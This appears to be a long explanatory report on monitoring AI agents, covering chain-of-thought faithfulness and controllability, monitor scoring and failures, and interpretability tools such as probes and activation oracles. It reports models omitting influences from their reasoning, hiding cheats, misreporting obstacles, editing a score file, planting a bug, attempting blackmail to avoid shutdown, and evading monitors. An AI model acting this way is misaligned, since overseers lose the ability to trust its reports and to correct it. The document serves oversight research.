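Text that is useful to the model may also be hard for a person to follow. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* therefore proposes two separate measures. *Legibility* is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. Any capable language model can score both with the paper's prompt, so tracking them would be practical for a shop.

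### What the text can omit or misstate

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues showed that models' explanations can be incomplete. They gave models example questions whose right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A) on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a similar test that Anthropic ran on reasoning models in April 2025. The researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

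A retrieved insight resembles such a hint, since both are text in the input that may change what the model does. If the same rates applied to the refund agent, an overseer who counted mentions of insight 112 would miss well over half of the chats it affected. The agent's rates could be quite different, because both models are old and an insight comes with a heading that encourages the model to use it. Even so, an overseer shouldn't treat the lack of a mention as evidence that an insight had no effect.

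In July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava objected to counting mentions in this way. As Exame reports, they showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other measures of faithfulness. Similarly, in the refund logs, the phrase "under the limit" reveals the influence of insight 112 without naming it, so the overseer should search for the insight's content as well as its number.

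In another part of the Anthropic study, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often justified these answers with false reasoning that didn't mention the hints. This is more worrying for an agent that learns, because the system that writes insights may use the reasoning as evidence, as ReasoningBank does. Suppose the refund agent pays because of the £20 limit but writes that the customer's story was convincing. The next insight might advise paying customers with convincing stories, and someone reading the stored insights wouldn't learn about the limit.

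An agent's reports about its own work and learning need checking too. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than an earlier model to omit known obstacles when reporting their work (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If the refund agent omits the failed order lookup from its report, the insight drawn from that report will omit it too. The store's records are better evidence of whether the agent has learned anything. When IBM's store failed to grow, counting its items would have revealed the fault, whatever the agent said about its progress.

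### Scoring what a monitor can tell

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model that the company released in September 2026, explains how OpenAI scores monitorability. One model performs a task. A second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, and OpenAI compares its answer with a label from a grader. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. The questions are of three types:

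- *Intervention*: OpenAI changes something in the agent's environment, such as adding a hint. Can the monitor tell whether the change influenced the answer?
- *Process*: The task has only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires certain theorems. Can the monitor tell which steps the model took?
- *Outcome property*: OpenAI can reliably measure some property of the result, such as whether the agent cheated on a coding test. Can the monitor predict it?

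The score depends on two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of innocent cases that it clears. OpenAI calls the score g-mean², the square of their geometric mean, which is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}$$

Multiplying the two rates prevents a monitor from scoring well by always giving the same answer. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a true negative rate of 0, so it scores 0. One that catches 80 per cent of real cases and clears 90 per cent of harmless ones scores 0.72.

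In these tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, and scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer. When the monitor saw only the reasoning, GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. On several tests, the gap largely closed when both models wrote long chains of thought.

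The gap did not close on two tests, one of which closely resembles the insight problem. In that test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to a set of health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of it. Astra's final answers cited the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the outputs did better with Astra. An overseer of the refund agent should therefore also read its replies to customers, since they may mention a reason that is missing from its written reasoning.

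Wording caused some of the remaining difference. On coding tasks that a model could complete only by cheating, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary code restructuring, while Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily a sign of deliberate concealment. A refund agent that wrote "simplified process for small orders" would be equally hard to catch by searching its text for "skip the check".

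The shop can run its own intervention test with the reruns it already needs for insight 112. Those reruns show in which chats the insight changed what the agent did. The manager can then give a monitor only the agent's reasoning from each chat and ask whether the insight changed what the agent did. If the monitor is right about nearly all the chats, reading the reasoning may be enough for routine checks of similar chats. If it is right about only half, the manager needs reruns for anything important.

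The reasoning can also show whether a rerun seemed realistic to the agent. In a November 2026 study that Exame describes, OpenAI looked for signs that six models suspected they were being tested. These signs appeared in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one evaluation, depending on the model, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of episodes from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If the refund agent writes that the customer seems to be a simulation, the manager should analyse that run separately. A model can also suspect a test without writing that down.

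### When the reasoning misleads the monitor

Reading an agent's reasoning doesn't always help a monitor catch violations. In a simulated security test by UK AISI (also described by Exame), GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. When it saw only the record of actions, it failed to flag 19 per cent of the runs that contained a violation. When it also saw the full chain of thought, it missed 51 per cent.

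OpenAI's system card doesn't give the number of records or a reason for the decline, so it doesn't establish that reasoning usually makes monitors worse. OpenAI's tests with GPT-6 Astra suggest that reasoning helps monitors, as do other experiments that found problems in the reasoning that were not visible in the actions. But a plausible explanation can evidently lead a monitor to drop a correct suspicion. Similarly, the AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation tended to side with the agent whose transcript they were reading.

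UK AISI suggests that models from the same family may share blind spots. It couldn't easily avoid this problem because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The institute reports that this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. Other outside evaluators have had even less access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had to compare Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought.

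A shop could reduce the risk by having its monitor judge each refund twice, first from the actions and payment records alone and then with the agent's reasoning added. If the monitor flags a refund the first time but clears it the second, a person should review the case. This requires an extra monitor call per refund, but it prevents a persuasive explanation from clearing a suspicious refund without human review.

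### Two proxies for monitorability

Tests of monitorability cover only the tasks their designers thought to include, so OpenAI also tracks two abilities that could make a model harder to monitor in general: how much it can do without written reasoning, and how well it can shape its reasoning when instructed to, which is called *controllability*.

To measure the first ability, OpenAI prevents the model from reasoning before it answers. Some tasks require an immediate number, so that the model can't work through the problem in its answer or a tool call. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more under these conditions than earlier models. It cites UK AISI tests suggesting that the length of tasks a model can manage without written reasoning, measured by how long they take a human, may have grown about tenfold. As this ability grows, fewer tasks are hard enough that the model needs written reasoning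 to do them.

Controllability tests come from CoT-Control, a public collection of more than 13,000 tasks that OpenAI and several universities introduced in March 2026. Each task pairs an ordinary benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word or using only lower-case letters. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. A low score is good for oversight because a model that can't control its reasoning in these ways probably can't hide a motive from someone reading it.

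The March results were reassuring. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the models tested scored below 10 per cent when the instruction concerned their reasoning, although the same models scored between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent when it concerned their final answer. GPT-5.2 used the forbidden word "XOR" several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used the word four more times. The Decoder gives the highest score as 36.1 per cent, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Shivam, in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, gives about 15.4 per cent. Both give the lowest as 0.1 per cent.

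OpenAI found that larger open-weight models scored somewhat higher on controlling their reasoning, though the gains shrank as the models grew. Longer reasoning and more training after the initial stage both lowered the score. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the score by up to four percentage points.

Six months later, the picture had changed. The table gives the scores that OpenAI has reported for its own models.

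| Model | Chains of thought that complied | Length at which OpenAI measured it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.2% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% | 10,000 characters |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 750 to 1,250 tokens |

The top two rows are not comparable with the rest, because ten thousand characters is roughly 2,500 tokens of English and longer reasoning is harder to control. The bottom three rows compare chains of similar length, so Astra's shorter reasoning can't explain its lead. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of instruction. When told to alternate upper- and lower-case letters, Astra did so throughout a correct physics calculation. When told to think about something else while answering a question, it described sunlight on a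 wooden desk and still answered correctly.

The second example combines the two abilities. Astra could fill its reasoning with an unrelated scene because it didn't need the text to find the answer. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can use ordinary, unrelated text to hide reasoning that it does need. So the argument from necessity seems to hold on the hardest tasks, but small refunds are far easier. Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, though far less often when a monitor could also see its actions.

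### How a model's training changes the proxies

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines where these changes come from. It follows a model from its first training to the later stages and examines how four factors affect the two proxies. According to Inc. Russia, the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

| Factor | Proxy it affects | Finding |
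|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text | Ability without written reasoning | Rises as prediction improves |
| Architecture, the design of the network | Ability without written reasoning | Rises with some changes |
| Reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely | Controllability | Can rise |
| Training on data that models generated | Controllability | Can rise |

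The study measures the quality of prediction by *perplexity*. For a text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_N$, the standard definition is:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})\right)$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

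Better prediction could lead to more reasoning without text because written documents skip steps. An invoice might list five prices and then a total without showing the addition. To predict the total correctly, a model has to do that addition within a single pass. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence and finds a strong correlation between a base model's perplexity and what its later versions can do without written reasoning. Larger models and more computing power could explain both. This makes little difference to an overseer, because developers will keep pursuing these as well as better prediction.

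Architecture affects the argument from necessity more directly. The same post cites a press report that Astra is a *looped transformer*, which passes its input through some of its layers several times before writing each token. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes a recent OpenAI design change similarly and warns that it may make the reasoning sparser. If a model goes through all its layers $k$ times, the minimum number of tokens in the earlier formula falls from $S/L$ to $S/(kL)$. With four passes, the 4,000-step task needs only 13 tokens instead of 50, which leaves the overseer less to read.

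The finding on reinforcement learning appears to contradict the March results. According to The Decoder, in March reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards had cut controllability to less than a tenth of its earlier level. Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI notes had not happened with previous models.

Both results can be true, because "reinforcement learning" covers many different kinds of training. The March experiment used one kind of reward on an open-weight model. Astra's training presumably contained a much wider range of tasks, and some of them may have rewarded following detailed instructions, a skill that could carry over to its reasoning. This is a guess, and OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it published the system card. OpenAI is fairly confident that Astra's training put no significant direct pressure on the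 chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the rise in controllability. It found that controllability rose as Astra became able to do more without written reasoning.

It no longer looks safe to assume that more reinforcement learning will keep controllability low as a side effect, though this was a reasonable hope in March. An overseer needs the controllability score for the particular model in use, updated after each round of training.

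Although OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies, it concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. But a model that can change its reasoning on request may never do so unasked, and Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests the more controllable models were no better at getting past a monitor. A model with low controllability can also leave important information out of its reasoning. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest controllability score in March, yet in Anthropic's earlier test it failed to mention 61 per cent of the hints that had changed its answers.

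Companies can regain some monitorability by using a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. Inc. Russia reports an earlier OpenAI finding that a fairly small model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger one with short reasoning, and is easier to monitor. However, it uses more computing power and takes longer. For the shop, longer reasoning might be worthwhile when the agent writes insights, because this happens at most once per chat and affects many later customers. The agent probably won't produce much useful reasoning about a small refund at any setting.

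### What this means for agents that learn from their own output

Most of the systems described so far don't change the model's weights, so their learning can't change how capable the model is without written reasoning. Controllability still matters because every insight is an instruction in the prompt. CoT-Control tests instructions from a user, but an agent could write similar ones for itself. An insight such as "For small orders, decide quickly without discussing the photo" might come from a harmless attempt to save time. A model like GPT-5.5 would probably keep discussing the photo anyway, but a model as controllable as Astra might comply, and the overseer would lose the sentence that showed the agent was skipping the check on purpose. The shop can guard against this by searching its saved insights for any about how to think or what to write down, and having a person approve them.

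If the shop trains the model on its agent's five-star chats, the lifecycle study applies more directly, since those chats are model-generated data, and controllability might rise. Selecting chats by rating could also unintentionally make the agent harder to monitor. If customers like fast replies, the highest-rated chats may also have the shortest reasoning, and the model would learn to write less of it. The shop should therefore measure reasoning length and controllability and run its own intervention test before and after each round of training, and keep the old weights in case the results get worse.

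The lifecycle study examined how a large developer trains its models, and a shop's small training run could have a weaker effect or none. The study still gives the shop a reason to check, particularly if the shop trains every month on chats from the previous month's model, because small changes could then accumulate.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Developers can also damage the chain of thought by grading it. Suppose the shop penalizes its agent during training whenever a monitor finds "skip the check" in the reasoning. The agent can avoid the penalty by asking for photos, or by refunding as before and leaving out the phrase. Training reinforces whichever it happens to try, and leaving out the phrase doesn't lower its star rating. The monitor's alerts would stop either way, so the shop couldn't tell from them which had happened. Many safety researchers therefore advise developers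 to reward only actions and results, and to only observe the reasoning.

It is easy to break this rule by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded chains of thought while training some of its models, investigated, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects on their monitorability. In Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer personally estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Because a company can grade chains of thought without intending to, an overseer should ask for a record of what each reward was based on.

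Not everyone thinks that developers should leave the reasoning entirely alone. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They measure this by *mutual information*. For a task $X$, a chain of thought $C$ and an output $Y$, the usual form is:

$$I(C; Y \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, C)$$

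$H$ is uncertainty. The first term is a reader's uncertainty about the output when they know only the task, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after they also read the reasoning. If the refund agent pays half of all small claims immediately and asks for a photo in the other half, a reader who sees only the claim has one bit of uncertainty, and reasoning that always reveals the decision removes that bit.

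The method needs no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so there is no particular monitor that the model could learn to evade. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable through compression, training against a monitor, and training on synthetic documents, respectively. Monitorability improved in all three. Monitors also became better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

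These results are encouraging, but an agent can earn the reward without explaining what caused its decision, which an overseer may want to know. An agent that writes "I will refund this now" would earn the full reward because a reader can predict exactly what it will do, even though the reader can't tell whether the reason was a photo, the customer's story or insight 112. The shop would still need its reruns to find out.

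Agents that learn through text can face similar pressure even though their weights don't change. If the system that writes insights can see the monitor's alerts, it may store advice such as "Explanations that mention skipping checks lead to delays; describe the refund as routine." To prevent this, the shop can keep the monitor's verdicts on the reasoning out of the trajectories that the agent reflects on, and correct the agent through rules about refunds instead. Reviewers should take the same care when they choose chats for training. If they discard every chat with suspicious reasoning but keep chats that have similar refunds and innocent-sounding explanations, the model will learn from those explanations.

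## Reading the model's internal activity

An agent can act on a reason that it leaves out of its written reasoning. An overseer may still be able to find that reason in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes while it processes its input. The weights stay the same from one chat to the next, but the activations depend on the input, so they differ between a chat where the customer sends a photo and one where the customer doesn't.

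The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and every layer reads this vector and adds to it. At the start, the vector encodes little more than which token it is. After the last layer, the model converts it into a prediction of the next token. The layers in between do most of the computation that an overseer would want to see. Models tend to represent a concept as a *direction*, a pattern spread over many of the numbers in the vector, so a single number rarely means anything by itself.

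The shop could read activations only if its agent ran on an open-weight model such as Qwen3-8B. That model has 36 layers, each producing 4,096 numbers per token, so storing every activation from a 5,000-token chat would take about 1.5 gigabytes. The shop can instead keep the exact text and weights, since running them again gives almost identical activations.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* tests for one concept that the overseer has chosen in advance. It takes the activations from one layer and produces a single score:

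$$p = \sigma\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\Big)$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector for token $j$, and $n$ is the number of tokens. For each token, the probe multiplies each number in the vector by its weight in $w$ and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the tokens and adds a constant $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the total to $p$, a number between 0 and 1. If $p$ is above a chosen threshold, the probe raises an alert.

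To train a probe for "this claim may be false", the shop would collect chats in which the customer's story is clearly consistent or clearly contradictory, and label them 0 or 1. It would record the activations at a middle layer and let a program adjust $w$ and $b$ to make this error as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i \big[\ell_i \ln p_i + (1-\ell_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

$\ell_i$ is the label of chat $i$ and $p_i$ is the probe's score for it. Confident wrong scores add the most to the error. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model's own weights. A probe doesn't need many examples. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes probes for a model's beliefs, fitted to 1,600 labelled statements using only the activation at each statement's last token.

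Probes need very little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as language models that read the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The researchers validated the probes on data that differed from the training set, such as long prompts and attempts to trick the model.

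The simple average in the formula worked poorly on long prompts. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a chat score +5 and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, so the probe misses the ten that matter. One solution that Kramár and colleagues tested takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest, which would be +5 here.

Even an accurate probe raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of the chats in which the agent pays a claim it has internally represented as doubtful, and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. The result depends heavily on how common such chats are:

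| In 10,000 chats | 20 doubtful payments | 2,000 doubtful payments |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 18 | 1,800 |
| False alarms | about 200 | 160 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 8% | 92% |

In the first case, a reviewer would read about twelve chats, rather than 500, to find one doubtful payment. A language model could sort the alerts first. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

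A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, so changing the activations is a better test of whether that information affects the model's behaviour. In *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, Jaiswal (2026) derived a direction for lying and shifted a model's activations along it towards honesty. The share of truthful answers rose from about 20 to 60 per cent, even though the prompt told the model to lie.

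### Breaking activations into features

A probe finds only what the overseer thought to look for. *Sparse autoencoders* start without a chosen concept and break an activation into many possible *features*, of which only a few are active at a time. According to the superposition hypothesis, a model represents more features than its vectors have numbers, so the features overlap and each number contributes to many of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them by writing the activation $h$ as a sum:

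$$h \approx b + \sum_j z_j(h)\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $z_j(h)$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for most features. Training rewards the autoencoder for rebuilding the original activation from as few features as possible. Another language model then usually labels each feature after reading texts in which the feature is strongly active. The output for a refund chat might be a list such as "damaged goods", "small amounts of money" and "apologies".

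Training the autoencoder is expensive, and labelling thousands of features adds to the cost. The labels can also be wrong or too broad. Researchers can test a feature by copying its strength from one prompt's activation into another's and checking whether the model's behaviour follows:

$$h' = h + \lambda\sum_{j \in J}\big[z_j(h_{\text{donor}}) - z_j(h)\big]d_j$$

$J$ is the set of features to copy, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this test for the verb a model prefers in a sentence. When five standard features were copied, none of the 512 edits to GPT-2 changed the verb to the donor's. The best alternative set succeeded in 9 per cent of cases on average. GPT-2 is small and old, so larger models may give better results, but an overseer shouldn't assume that a well-labelled feature controls the behaviour its label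 describes.

### Putting activations into words

An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model trained further to answer questions about activations. The overseer gives it activations from the agent and a question in plain English, such as "Does the model suspect that the customer is lying?" The original training, described in *Activation Oracles* (2025), used about a million examples. It took 10 hours on one H100 chip for Qwen3-8B and 90 hours on a newer chip for a model with 70 billion weights, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

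The oracle's answer is fluent text that doesn't indicate how certain it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle may also reach a correct answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activation, in which case the overseer could have just read the text. The same paper proposes using better training conversations and giving the oracle activations from several layers and tokens at once. Further training can also create blind spots for particular concepts, which *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies.

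A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question about it. It consists of two adapted copies of the model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a short description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, which favors descriptions that contain information about the original.

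That reward doesn't require the description to be true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether reconstruction scores could identify the right description of an activation. They did in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations. But when the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one, two or four false claims, they identified the original only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A good reconstruction score therefore shows that the description belongs to this activation, but is only weak evidence that any particular sentence in it is true.

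The false claims can be specific. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report a description of a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The description correctly mentioned Korean language and culture but placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. Penalising false claims throughout training made the descriptions vaguer, so Bazzani and Mossing applied the penalty only in a short final phase, which improved accuracy substantially with little extra vagueness. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary NLA training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, kept the benefit and slowed the growth of such details in three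 model families.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLAs can catch a model inventing information. They gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which it made up a result without saying so. Another model then judged whether descriptions of the invented passage indicated a fabrication. It wrongly flagged about 1 per cent of the descriptions of honest passages. But each passage had 48 descriptions, so if an overseer treated any single flag as an alarm and the errors were independent, about 38 per cent of honest passages would trigger a false alarm.

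NLAs also take too much compute to run on every token of a long chat. Averaging the activations over a passage reduces the compute needed. This helped with fabrications, whose signs were present throughout the invented passage, but made it harder to recover a secret word that was mostly detectable at a single token.

### The words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues developed a cheaper method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. Their *Jacobian lens* lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either now or later. To build it, they measured how a small change to an activation in layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts:

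$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

$\mathbb{E}$ means the average over texts and pairs of tokens $t$ and $t'$, and the fraction is a table of sensitivities. To read an activation, one multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and uses the model's last step to convert the result into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Averaging separates what the model is generally ready to output from what a particular sentence leads it to output next. Once $J_\ell$ has been calculated for each layer, each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer.

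The method found things the models had not written. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file containing the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared among the top words. In another test, it failed to find a bug and decided to plant one. "Panic" appeared among the top words when it changed its approach, and "fake" appeared before its text contained any word related to deception.

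Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations to check that these words affect the model's answers. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, and when they swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model named rugby. They also split the model's representations of such concepts into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in the representation. Yet swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5 per cent.

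That leaves most of the model's activity out of view. The lens reads single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It doesn't show how concepts relate, so "photo" and "unnecessary" could both appear without revealing whether the agent considers the photo unnecessary. Some lists make no sense, including most of those from roughly the first third of the layers.

Routine processing also bypasses the part that the lens can read. When a model continued a story set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the list. The word did appear when the model was asked when the events happened. If the refund agent compares £14.50 with £20 as automatically, the lens may not show the comparison. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not comfortable claiming that the lens is sufficient for monitoring, partly because a well-practised bad habit could also bypass it.

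### Checking one insight

The three checks below apply these methods to insight 112. They are proposals based on tests of other models, because researchers seem to have hardly used these methods on agents that learn from their own insights. The main exception is the gradient measurement that Zhao, Wang and colleagues made on ExpeL. Jaiswal's thesis covers agents with a reflection memory in one chapter and the lying direction in another, but its listed experiments don't combine them.

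**The shop can compare activations with and without the insight.** It runs the same chat both ways and subtracts one set from the other at the token just before the refund. Any added text changes the activations, so the shop also needs a run with a harmless sentence of the same length in place of the insight. If the insight lowers the score of the "this claim may be false" probe and the harmless sentence doesn't, the insight may be making the agent less suspicious.

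A difference in activations may still have no effect on the refund. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared two models' responses to moral dilemmas with and without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. A small added module edited the activations from dilemmas without the suggestion to resemble those from dilemmas with it, but this didn't necessarily reproduce the change in the models' answers. Training the module to match the answers worked better.

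**Checking whether the insight's concepts are active when the agent acts.** The shop could use the Jacobian lens to look for "limit" or "photo" at the moment of payment. A positive result would be weak evidence, because Gurnee and colleagues found that mentioning a concept can activate it almost as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Telling a model to ignore a concept also activated it to some extent. An agent that disregards insight 112 could therefore still have "photo" among its top words.

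Suppressing the concept would give better evidence. Gurnee and colleagues did this in a test where an assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that the situation was a test in 71 per cent of runs, and attempted blackmail in none of 180. When they removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in only 3 per cent of runs, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The shop could suppress "limit" in the same way and see whether the agent starts asking for photos, although the word may have other uses in the chat.

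**White-box methods have their best record in finding considerations that are missing from the written reasoning.** Bazzani and Mossing report that NLAs helped auditors find cases in which Claude Opus 4.8 appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its output mentioned. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an activation oracle whether a model believes it is in an evaluation or in real use, and does so in both orders because an oracle may favour the option it reads last. The shop could similarly ask an oracle whether the agent considers the claim true or false, and review the refunds where the answer is "false" but the written reasoning expresses no doubt.

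This can only reveal a doubt that the agent has, and the refund agent may skip the check without ever considering fraud.

None of the three checks is a good substitute for rerunning the chat without the insight. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders help to predict the effect of changing a prompt. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function in 26 of 30 attempts. Renaming two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 in 30. Claude Opus 4.8 and two other models had to predict from the original transcript whether such an edit would make a large difference, and none of the three tools improved their predictions.

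The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The NLA descriptions stated a cause for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing found a similar limit when they used NLAs to tell whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither longer training nor any of their improvements raised the score. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise.

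The same tools did help in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden habit into a model and an auditor had to discover it. An insight in the prompt is more like the case Karvonen and colleagues studied, since the overseer can already read the text and wants to know its effect.

### Current use and the case for optimism

Google DeepMind has used findings by Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini, and Anthropic's researchers use NLAs when they audit models before release. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI interviewed 25 experts and call white-box methods a promising backstop. But they conclude that these methods are not yet mature enough to make up for other oversight that may be lost, for instance if written reasoning becomes less informative.

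These methods are still worth developing. A model that writes no reasoning still produces activations, so shorter chains of thought don't remove this source of evidence. UK AISI's Alignment Project also notes that white-box methods might work even if a model can lie convincingly. The cases of the edited score file and the planted bug support this, but they are selected examples and don't show how often the lens would miss similar behaviour. Outsiders can also test the lens, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

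### Why a probe can fail after an update

A probe fits the activations of one version of the agent. If the shop trains the model further, the activations for the same chat can change. Suppose training adds the same shift $\delta$ to all of them. The probe's score before the final squeeze then becomes

$$w^{\top}(x+\delta) + b = (w^{\top}x + b) + w^{\top}\delta$$

If doubtful payments used to score +2 and other chats −2, a threshold of 0 separated them. A shift that lowers every score by 3 moves them to −1 and −5, so the probe raises no alerts, although the two groups are as far apart as before. A manager who watched only the number of alerts would think the doubtful payments had stopped.

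*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports this kind of failure. During fine-tuning, the original probe's average score for harmful answers fell below its fixed boundary, and eventually the probe flagged none of them. A newly fitted probe could still tell harmful answers from harmless ones. Probes that the researchers kept refitting turned by up to about 90 degrees from the original. In the simplest case, a probe that is off by an angle $\theta$ detects only a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the difference between the two groups, which is half at 60 degrees and nothing at 90.

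This was a severe test because the training used the probe's scores, which put pressure on the model to evade it. The shop would create similar pressure if it chose training chats for their low probe scores. Ordinary training may do less damage. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes fitted to base models still worked after those models had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning. So a measured change in the activations is a reason to test a probe, but doesn't show that it has failed.

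Storing insights as text doesn't change the model's weights, so the directions that represent concepts stay the same. The prompt does change, though. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts fail on long ones, so a probe trained when the store held ten short insights may do worse when it holds a hundred. The text of an insight can also trigger a probe directly. A probe for skipped checks might respond to the words "skip the damage check" in every chat where the system retrieves insight 112, whether or not the agent skips the check. Scoring only the tokens that the agent writes would reduce this problem, though the activations at those tokens can still carry information from the insight.

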